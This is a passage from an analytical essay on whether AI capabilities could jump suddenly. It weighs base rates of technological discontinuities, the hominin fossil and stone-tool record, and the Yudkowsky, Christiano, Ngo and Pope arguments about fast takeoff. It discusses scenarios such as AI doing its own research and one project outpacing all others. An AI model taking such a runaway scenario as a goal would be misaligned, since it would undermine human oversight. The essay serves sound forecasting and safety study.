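To estimate how common jumps are among technologies in general, Sempere took 50 from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had made a big jump. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8%. That guess looks reasonable, because AI Impacts also studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably made a big jump, and found large, robust jumps in three.

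Sempere's yearly rate is more fragile because it depends on when we start counting. If we count from 1750, or from the start of a technology if that came later, the first big jump took 88 years on average, so a technology that jumps at all has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year. If we count from the earliest mention of each technology, the average is 1,055 years and the yearly chance is 0.1%.

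For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to about 30%, at perhaps 2% a year if one happens at all, and admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis. One reason for it was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, looked like a possible jump. Critics replied that OpenAI had built GPT-3 by following a known relationship between a model's size and its performance, which makes it close to a textbook case of continuous progress.

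Critics also disputed some of the twelve big jumps. For example, Sempere had included a type of transistor from 1959, but the amount of computation a dollar could buy kept growing at about the same rate when that transistor appeared. Other jumps, such as the first powered flight, introduced a new ability in a field where few people were working, so they are weak evidence about a field with thousands of researchers and many products.

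Another objection is that a jump in AI progress need not happen at human level. If a technology has a 24% chance of a big jump over a century and spends ten years near the level we care about, the chance of a jump during those years might be only 2% or 3%. This is a good correction to the 24%, but it applies less to AI Impacts' 14%, which is already the chance that a jump passes over a given level.

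Critics say that whether a technology jumped is the wrong question, because steady progress can still reach some people suddenly. Ship sizes may have grown smoothly for European shipbuilders, but people in Tokugawa Japan, who had cut themselves off from most foreign trade, encountered the larger ships all at once. This is arguably a threshold effect rather than a jump in the technology, but governments that aren't following AI closely could be surprised in the same way.

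### Which trends jumped, and how AI compares

The type of measure made a big difference. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but aren't the main point, from measures of how well something serves its purpose. The table includes jumps that weren't robust:

| Type of measure | Example | Trends | Trends with a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 11 |
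| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0 |
| Other | Total production of books | 8 | 1 |

The groups are small, and several trends within a group measure nearly the same thing, such as the height of the tallest structure under different definitions. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people make steadier progress on what they care about most. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was around one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and often needed a new barrel. Its builders wanted to frighten Parisians. Others may have been able to shoot that high earlier but had no reason to.

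Transatlantic speed was another common source of jumps, for the same reason the 1919 flight was so abrupt. Jumps were also more common in irregular trends. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This may be partly circular, since a jump can itself make a trend look irregular.

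AI's general ability differs from the measures that jumped most. It is what developers sell, so it is much closer to the purpose of the product than a ship's size was, and a great many people are working to improve it. A score on one narrow benchmark is more like a product feature, so a jump there should surprise us less. AI does resemble the aircraft of 1910 in that a system can already be much faster than people at a job it can't yet do reliably enough. It might also resemble nuclear physics, if there is an important idea that nobody has thought to look for, but the survey doesn't show whether there is.

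The results made Grace think large jumps were more common than she had thought before, though still not that common. A month later, the AI Impacts page about AGI still called the base rate for large jumps "extremely low". That fits a rate of 0.1% a year, but not a 14% chance of jumping past a given level, even if selection has inflated the 14%.

A harder problem is that a century is the wrong unit for measuring jumps in a fast-moving field. Explosives had improved so slowly that a 2,250-fold leap equalled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In a technology that doubles every year, the same leap would equal 11 years of progress. A hundred-year jump would multiply performance by about 10³⁰, which is so large that it is hardly worth forecasting. In 2020 one of Sempere's critics imagined a secret AI project costing $1 trillion, when the largest known ones cost around $100 million. At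 the rate developers were then increasing their computing power, even that 10,000-fold leap in spending would have equalled slightly less than four years of progress.

AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years of progress, and it describes progress in computer chess as smooth despite a four-year jump. But four years of progress in a single step would be a serious shock to a lab that tests its safety methods on the current system and expects the next one to be similar. Grace listed the distribution of smaller steps among the questions for future work. Without that distribution, there is no good base rate for jumps of two to five years, the sizes that would matter most in AI.

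## Reading the hominin record

People who expect a sharp threshold most often cite the origin of human abilities, which the survey of technologies leaves out. We and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, and today chimpanzees crack nuts with stones while people build telescopes. That gap could have opened in one leap or in thousands of small steps. We can't tell which by comparing the two living species, because everything in between has died out. To learn the history, we need to study the hominins, which are humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees.

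The hominin record is very coarse, since we can typically date a fossil find only to within about 100,000 years, or some 3,700 generations. A change spread over a thousand generations would look instantaneous to us, even though it would have been far too slow for anyone to notice at the time.

### Brain size

Hominin brains roughly tripled in size over three million years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, close to a great ape's, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. That is an average increase of only about 4% per 100,000 years, but the average doesn't show whether the growth was steady.

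*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) compares skull volumes from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago with six possible patterns, including random drift, no change, and a long standstill followed by growth. Steady growth fitted best by far. The average can rise because brains grow within existing species, because a larger-brained species appears, or because a smaller-brained one dies out. Sorting the fossils into few species attributes 88% of the increase to growth within species, and sorting them into many attributes 64%, so it is the main source either way.

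Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls covering about seven million years. They allowed for body size, since larger species tend to have larger brains, and ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to account for uncertain dates and disputed species. Brains grew over time within species, while the number of times a lineage had split did not help predict brain size. The growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The main weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching estimate of body mass, so they filled in values from the range for the same species. Filling them in a different way gave the same result.

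Neither study rules out bursts of growth. Du and colleagues calculated that natural selection of ordinary strength would enlarge brains by about a fifth in 300,000 years. In every period but one, brains within a lineage grew more slowly than that. If selection was steady, it must have been so weak that biologists could hardly distinguish it from no selection. Du and colleagues think it more likely that brains grew in short episodes separated by long pauses, and that the record is too coarse to show the pauses.

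Gaps in the record can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose brains in one region grew steadily from 900 to 1,000 cubic centimetres over 300,000 years, and we have skulls only from the beginning and the end. The growth would look like a single step, perhaps even the arrival of a new species.

Some researchers do see long pauses. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined the results of fourteen studies and found little change until 2 million years ago. Brains then grew until 1.5 million years ago, stood still until 700,000 years ago, and grew again until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) also finds that brain size often stood still. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) instead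 found, like Püschel and colleagues, that brains grew at an accelerating rate relative to bodies. These accounts disagree about the shape of the curve, but even the shorter of Gingerich's two growth phases lasted half a million years. There is fairly good evidence that the rate of growth changed, but no good evidence of one great leap in size.

#### A larger primate brain

The human brain also seems to follow the ordinary rules for primates. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group reported in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. It stands out for its total of about 86 billion neurons, more than any other primate has. The group suggests that our ancestors may have escaped an energy limit that stops other apes from sustaining so many neurons.

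This is evidence against the idea that we have a fundamentally new type of brain, but counting cells can't reveal new connections between them. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, October 2026), a review, notes that the shape of the frontal lobes changed after 1.7 million years ago, and that brains became more like ours in other ways during the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago.

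Estimates of how far our brains exceed the size expected for our bodies depend on the line or curve used to set that expectation. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) used 4,679 animal species to show that the relationship between brain and body size is curved on logarithmic scales, where biologists had long assumed a straight line.

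Size is also a poor guide to what a brain can do. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres and made sophisticated stone tools. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* (2025) argues that another small-brained species deliberately dealt with its dead. Other researchers dispute this, and Key says nobody has yet linked artefacts to *Homo naledi*. But *floresiensis* is enough to show that we can't infer a species' abilities from brain volume alone. Brains could have grown smoothly while abilities changed abruptly, much as the boats' range grew smoothly until they could reach the island.

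### Stone tools

Tools are closer to a record of ability, and stone tools survive for millions of years. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone tools by counting the steps needed to make them. They wanted to date the start of cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

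They needed to know how complex a tool could be without it. For this they counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by modern people with no training in stoneworking, and by experimenters who struck flakes at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* report these ranges:

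| Tools | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Made without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

For well over two million years, hominins mostly made tools that an untrained person could work out how to make alone. After about 600,000 years ago, some of their tools were far too complex for that. This is the best evidence in the record for a fairly sharp change, and it predates our own species. An earlier version of the study found that Neanderthals and their close relatives used 9 to 13 steps to make their tools and early modern humans used 7 to 15, but it compared only 17 cases.

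It is less certain that the rise was sudden. The 2024 study covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, and most of the sites in such collections are recent. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), the dissertation that contains the earlier version, had 12 sites from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from after. If one tradition in twenty used ten or more steps in every period, we would have a 46% chance of finding at least one such tradition among 12 sites and a 90% chance among 44. The maximum number of steps could therefore easily appear to jump even if the share of these traditions had stayed the same.

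Paige tested for this by estimating when the maximum number of steps began to rise faster. The raw data gave a 90% range of 40,000 to 740,000 years ago. When Paige removed recent sites until they were as sparse as the early ones, the range widened to nearly the whole period from 3.39 million years ago to the present, though the last million years remained the most likely. The median number of steps, which depends much less on the number of sites, also roughly doubled between the earlier and later parts of the record. We can be fairly confident that tools became more complex, but much less confident that they did so abruptly.

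The date also depends on how much added complexity we require. In 2022 Paige put the first technologies beyond the reach of apes and random flaking at about 1.8 million years ago. The 2024 study moved the start of dependence on cumulative culture to 600,000 years ago, because tools made between those dates were only slightly more complex than the comparison group. Someone who thinks a slight difference is enough can place the threshold more than a million years earlier.

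The counts rely on published descriptions, which have several problems. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) records which of 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone or shaping the edges of a core, appear in published reports. Archaeologists tend to describe the most advanced tools at a site in most detail. The dataset also has nothing from South America, West Africa or most of Asia. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (2025), about a site in Israel, adds that some apparent differences between sites may exist only because research teams use different terms.

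Counting steps can also leave out how they fit together. In one analysis, early toolmakers had to manage the position of the stone, the grip on the hammer and the blow to strike a flake. Later toolmakers also prepared the striking surface. This added only one element, but it involved its own smaller tasks, so the plan went from four levels to six. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) compared chimpanzees' tool use with stoneworking in this way. The plans behind late hand-axes were clearly deeper than the chimpanzees', but on some measures, making Oldowan tools, the oldest common stone tools, was no different from chimpanzee tool use.

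#### What the stones leave out

Wood, rope and hide rarely survive, so a long gap in the record may be a gap only in stone tools. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that nets or wooden structures may have become complex before 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace. Key's review lists regular bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000, definite use of fire by 780,000, and wooden structures and spears by at least 400,000. These dates span more than a million years, and each practice may have begun earlier. From the spacing of known sites, Key estimates that hominins were flaking stone 3.9 million years ago, about 600,000 years before the oldest known tools.

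### The debate over modern behaviour

The best-known claim of a sudden change concerns our own species. For a long time, most archaeologists thought that art, ornaments and elaborate tools had appeared together in Europe around 50,000 years ago. By then, people with skeletons much like ours had lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, explained the delay by proposing that a late genetic change had reorganised the brain without altering the skull, perhaps allowing fully modern language.

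Klein's idea accounts for the delay between modern bodies and modern behaviour. It is hard to test with fossils because they don't preserve the brain's wiring. Archaeological and genetic evidence have both made it less plausible.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks reviewed the African sites in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They found evidence of blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance transport of materials dating from tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution, and in some cases more than 200,000 years before. These appeared at different times and in widely separated places. They concluded that modern behaviour developed gradually in Africa and looked sudden in Europe because people brought it with them when they arrived. If so, the European record would show an abrupt change even if no human ability had changed abruptly anywhere.

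Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reject the idea that complex behaviour appeared suddenly as a package, and any simple link to a change in the brain. They also reject a steady build-up across the whole of Africa. Innovations appeared in one region and not in others, lasted for different lengths of time, and sometimes disappeared, which fits neither a single threshold nor a smooth curve. Scerri and Will think people across Africa had similar mental abilities but expressed them differently, depending on factors such as population size and how well groups were connected.

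Some researchers still defend a late change. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (2019) argues that long standstills followed every earlier innovation, until new behaviours began to accumulate in Africa about 100,000 years ago. People were mixing pigments and piercing shells for ornaments, and by about 80,000 years ago they were engraving geometric patterns at Blombos Cave in South Africa. This account avoids the mistake of placing the start of the change in Europe, but it relies heavily on a few rich sites on the South African coast, so discoveries elsewhere could change it.

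The genetic evidence doesn't favour a change as late as 50,000 years ago. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports that one genetic variant proposed as the cause was later found in Neanderthals. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) argues that human populations began to separate about 135,000 years ago and that, since all their descendants have language, the capacity for it must be at least that old. This argument isn't conclusive, because later mixing could have spread a useful gene between populations. But anyone who dates the change to 50,000 years ago still has to explain how it reached everyone.

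The absence of art or ornaments at a site is weak evidence about the minds of the people who lived there. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* examined nearly everything that three modern African forager groups make and use. Many fully modern peoples would leave little that an archaeologist could recognise as a sign of modern behaviour. In Klein's case, people 150,000 years ago could therefore have been just like us and still left the record that we find.

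### Apes and children

Experiments with living apes can suggest what changed, though not when. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half for *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool, and six were social, such as copying a solution or following a gaze. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees about 36%.

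Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children are especially good at learning from others, rather than at every mental task, and that this later gives them access to what their society knows. If that is right, a fairly specific difference early in life could produce an enormous difference in adults.

Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair because a human tested everyone. The children dealt with their own species and had a parent nearby, while the apes dealt with another species. This is a serious problem for the social tasks. But general discomfort can't explain the apes' lower social scores, since the chimpanzees did as well as the children on physical tasks with human testers.

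A later result casts doubt on the physical tasks instead. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the same tests to 18 baboons and macaques in 2012, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of them. Either chimpanzees are hardly cleverer than monkeys, or the tests miss differences in ability. If the tests do miss differences, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers may not show that their abilities are equal.

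In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue for a much deeper division. On their view, other animals notice how things look and what tends to follow what, but only people reason about relations between relations. For example, we can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, though the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think this one difference underlies language and our understanding of causes and other minds.

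Some animals seem to pass simple tests of this ability. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues showed crows a pair of matching shapes and let them choose between another matching pair and a pair that didn't match. The crows chose correctly without training on that problem. Penn and colleagues had already questioned such results because an animal can succeed by noticing how varied each picture looks. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie replied to them that some of the difference between humans and other animals may come from language and culture rather than from the brain we are born with. Chimpanzees who have learned a symbol for "same" do better on these problems, and children improve as they learn words for relations.

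Even if Penn and colleagues are right about the difference, it may have developed gradually. We are comparing the two ends of a process that lasted seven million years, and small steps could add up to a difference in kind over that time.

The comparison with animals is also changing. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees solved a puzzle box in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. So chimpanzees can copy something they apparently couldn't invent, an ability many researchers had treated as a human speciality. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to new land. Over several generations, the sheep extended their migrations and got better at finding fresh grass. Chimpanzees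 have some of the abilities that cumulative culture requires, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no evidence that they have built up anything beyond three-part tools.

### Cumulative culture as a threshold

One explanation is that knowledge starts to accumulate only when enough people copy each other well enough to gain more knowledge than they lose. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave a simple model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

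Everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount α. But copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and now and then a learner does better than the teacher through luck or insight. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

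change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners. With β set at 1, the model gives these changes per generation:

| Number of learners | 100 | 300 | 615 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy (α = 7) | −1.8 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Easier to copy (α = 6) | −0.8 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.4 |

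The harder skill declines in populations below about 615 and improves in larger ones. Better teaching would lower α from 7 to 6 and the threshold to about 227. A modest improvement in copying can therefore help as much as nearly tripling the population. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) gives a reason to think that teaching mattered in the Middle Pleistocene, when hominins began to fix stone points to wooden shafts. This skill would have been very hard to learn just by watching.

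Skill changes gradually when a population crosses the threshold. With α at 7, a population of 550 loses about 0.11 units of skill per generation and one of 700 gains about 0.13, so nobody would notice a difference in a lifetime. After 400 generations, or roughly 11,000 years, the smaller population has lost 45 units and the larger has gained 51. Archaeologists who could date sites only to within 100,000 years might see this divergence as sudden.

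Culture as a whole also has no single threshold. With α at 3, a population of 12 is enough to improve a skill, while with α at 9, it takes about 4,600. As populations grew and shrank, different skills would have crossed their thresholds at different times, and some would have dropped back below them. This is close to the scattered African record that Scerri and Will describe. Separate thresholds may also explain the Oldowan. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap among African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. They seem to have copied well enough to keep a simple skill for more than a million years without adding much to it.

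Henrich's model produces steady improvement once a population is past the threshold. Growth may speed up if people also combine existing ideas, a possibility that Paige emphasises. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of possible pairs. The slope would then change at the threshold and keep getting steeper.

#### Does population size really matter?

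Henrich developed the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a few thousand people there. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland, and they had stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Dwight Read objected in 2006 that a simple set of tools may have suited the island's conditions. If so, the Tasmanians gave up techniques they didn't need, and their small population had little to do with it.

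Comparisons between living or recent societies give mixed evidence on whether larger populations have more complex toolkits. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Krist Vaesen and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that studies of hunter-gatherers, who are the better comparison for most of the hominin record, generally find no link between population size and toolkit complexity. In those studies, the risk of going hungry is a better predictor of complexity than population size.

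The mathematics also depends on how complexity is defined. In Henrich's model, skill is one quantity that can always rise a little. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) treats a technology as complex when its parts depend closely on one another, so that changing one part can spoil the rest. Population size then matters much less, because a thousand people making small changes to a bow will mostly produce worse bows.

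## Deciding what human evolution implies for AI

The hominin record shows brains and tools changing over millions of years, with no well-dated leap. People who expect a sharp threshold in AI can accept that, because their argument depends less on how fast our ancestors changed than on how little seems to separate us from chimpanzees. It runs as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains.
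2. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees have.
3. So a small change in a thinking system can produce a huge change in what it can do.
4. AI is enough like a brain for the same to be true of it.
5. So a small improvement may turn a fairly harmless AI into one that transforms the world.

Hardly anyone disputes the two facts at the start, but people disagree about whether the small change in the brain made the difference and whether AI development is enough like evolution for the lesson to apply.

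### The argument in Yudkowsky's writings

Yudkowsky used the example of human evolution against Hanson in 2008, and the two debated the same themes live in 2011, as Dai and Crowley note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing any, and that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these talking apes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

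The Skeptic turns out to be wrong, despite sounding sensible, but the Believer can only guess why. Learning might compound during childhood, a brain might become powerful enough to control itself, or adding one missing component might make a new kind of ability possible.

In the 2013 paper on returns to intelligence, Yudkowsky says the human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks most of the difference lies in its algorithms. He argues that evolution would have needed much less time if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to make a human. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on size but grant that the brain improved in small steps.

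If human intelligence came mainly from brain size, more computing power might be enough for AI to cross a similar threshold. If it came mainly from better algorithms, someone has to find the right design first. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI models can grow very quickly, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, four years later. That is about five fourfold increases. The models improved a great deal, but no single fourfold increase opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and us. This is some evidence against the simple size explanation, though parameters are not neurons, and models may not have reached the critical size yet.

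### What natural selection was favouring

The best-known objection comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on making technology, doing science or building up culture, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities, even though simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them. Once circumstances began to reward such abilities, they could improve very quickly.

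Suppose a breeder selects horses only for pulling power for 200 years and then starts to select for speed. The horses' speed would stay roughly flat for two centuries and then rise steeply, even though the breeder's methods had not improved. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with naming the objection in 2020.

Christiano adds that selection doesn't favor traits because they will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. This fits the survey of technologies, which found that large jumps were common in product features but absent from measures of how well a product did its job. On Christiano's account, science was like a product feature,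 because natural selection wasn't optimizing for it.

AI Impacts infers that if someone had selected for human-like success from the start, there should at some point have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat worse at everything. Early language models look rather like that, since they could write a passable paragraph about almost anything years before they could do research.

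In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky answered Christiano that nothing selected our ancestors for building nuclear power stations either. Selection favoured skill at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to handle chemistry and metallurgy. So at least one small change brings a great many abilities at once, whatever produced it. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano shows only that AI might develop differently, and then assumes that it will develop smoothly. But Yudkowsky concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are trying for general ability.

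This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the human case is irrelevant. It is less convincing as a forecast, because Christiano can accept that such a design exists. The disagreement is over whether developers will discover it late, after building nothing nearly as good.

#### A cliff or a steep slope?

The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that Christiano's objection supports the opposite conclusion. We can picture every possible brain as a point on a map, with its intelligence as the elevation. Evolution moves across the map in tiny steps, because children differ only a little from their parents. If intelligence still rose sharply, the map must contain a cliff. A developer who always moves in the steepest uphill direction is then more likely to reach a cliff than a process that optimizes for something else.

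A reader of the essay objected that evolution may have had no consistent direction toward greater intelligence until recently, and that intelligence then increased quickly but continuously. If so, human evolution is little evidence for or against a sharp transition in AI. The hominin record supports this objection, because its dates are too coarse to distinguish a sudden jump from thousands of small steps.

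The essay also expresses doubt that developers aim at intelligence itself. They have mostly trained AI on narrow substitutes for it, such as winning a game, so general ability might still emerge as a by-product.

### Could developers miss something simple?

Christiano's objection fails if developers can go as long as evolution did without finding a simple improvement. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thinks they can. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Ngo also suspects that we would not have predicted that learning from others would be so valuable to chimpanzees if we had never seen an example. He gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

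An oversight may also matter more in AI than in other fields, because computing power keeps growing. If a new idea works better on bigger computers, the jump gets larger the longer the idea goes unnoticed. For example, an idea that would double performance on this year's computers might multiply it tenfold if developers found it five years from now. But if more computing power can replace the idea, growth in computing power makes progress smoother. Ngo guesses that the first case is now more likely. The transformer, whose advantage grew with computing power, supports this guess.

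#### Why don't chimpanzees have more culture?

Ngo also asks whether evolution really missed something simple. He gives rough odds on three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching:

- **Selection didn't favour these skills (45%).** Language is no use without both a speaker and a listener, and a listener has to trust what the speaker says. This fits Christiano's account best. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and chimpanzees and other animals show some altruism.
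- **The skills weren't yet useful (40%).** If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about 10 learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more valuable, even to a breeder who had been selecting for culture all along.
- **The skills were too complicated (15%).** Chimpanzees may have lacked other abilities that language requires. If AI is similar, some of its skills may improve rapidly once it has what they depend on.

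Only the first explanation supports Christiano, so the odds are slightly against him on Ngo's figures. But the copying example is weaker evidence for a sharp transition than it seems, because different skills would cross their thresholds at different times, as in Henrich's model. Sharp gains in separate skills could therefore add up to a gradual gain in culture.

Ngo shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and he calls Christiano's objection plausible but far from fully convincing. He also accepts that people can do whatever an AI can't, while an animal has to manage everything for itself. That is a reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow gradually even if developers miss large ideas.

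### Knowledge that outlives the learner

A different objection is that if our achievements come mostly from culture, the knowledge that groups have built up, comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain doesn't show that a small change in a brain has huge effects. AI Impacts is unsure whether we owe our success to better individual minds or to groups that share what they learn. The experiments with toddlers and chimpanzees point towards sharing.

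*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives the most precise version. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the balance of genes once. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost. But if culture saves just one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Brains had been learning quickly all along, so knowledge could start building up this fast once culture preserved some of it, without any sudden improvement in brains.

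According to Pope, AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models combined would have used only 11% as much as the newest. Even perfect reuse of the earlier work would therefore be a modest gain, far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

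Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human takeoff, and AI lacks it, then evolution provides no evidence about AI. The logic is sound, but the first condition is hard to meet, because researchers still disagree about whether people differ from apes mainly in social learning or in a deeper kind of reasoning. Someone who is 80% sure of Pope's explanation should give the argument from evolution much less weight, but still some.

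The comparison also leaves out what AIs learn while in use. An AI that works on a user's problem for hours often loses most of what it worked out when the session ends, much as an animal's learning dies with it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a lack of memory is holding AI back, and adding that memory would prevent this loss. If developers found a good way to pool what millions of copies learn, progress could speed up. How much would depend on how much useful learning is now lost, which Pope's figures don't cover.

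Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the objection from culture. They say that language and science may have been thresholds for our ancestors but not for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the beginning. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later look at the 2008 predictions, concludes that Hanson was closer to the truth about the importance of human-made content, because the most exciting systems relied heavily on imitating experts and mostly didn't create new knowledge. Those systems did depend on human material, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI can now add to it.

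#### Something faster than culture

Yudkowsky's side can grant nearly everything Pope says about our past and still reply that if culture overtook genes because it could try out and keep improvements more quickly, an even quicker process could overtake culture. Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 paper that signals travel through the brain at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and live through the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours.

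This shows that culture is probably not the fastest possible process, but not that AI will suddenly move to a faster one. Christiano argued in 2021 that culture should have overtaken genetic evolution at about the time the two were equally fast, so we should expect AI to overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, after a period in which it contributed somewhat less. Yudkowsky replied by asking when exactly human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution. Nobody can give a date, which is a fair point against using prehistory to predict how long the crossover will last. But AI research is much easier to observe than prehistory, and we can measure how much of it AI does.

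Pope also thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI that does AI research or gathers its own training data. Progress might speed up around the time AI contributes more to it than people do. Pope expects this to be less abrupt than the human takeoff, because neither process would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster. The two sides are then disagreeing about the feedback loop in AI research, and estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find are much better evidence about that loop than comparisons between humans and chimpanzees.

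### Who gets the benefit

In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson raised a different worry about the comparison. Species can't easily exchange useful genes, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire our ancestors' improvements. Among humans, inventions spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. He asked why improvements to one AI wouldn't soon spread to others. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't just install a better brain algorithm. That is true, but a rival company could install a better algorithm in its own AI if it learned how the algorithm worked. Human evolution is therefore poor evidence that one AI project would leave all the others behind.

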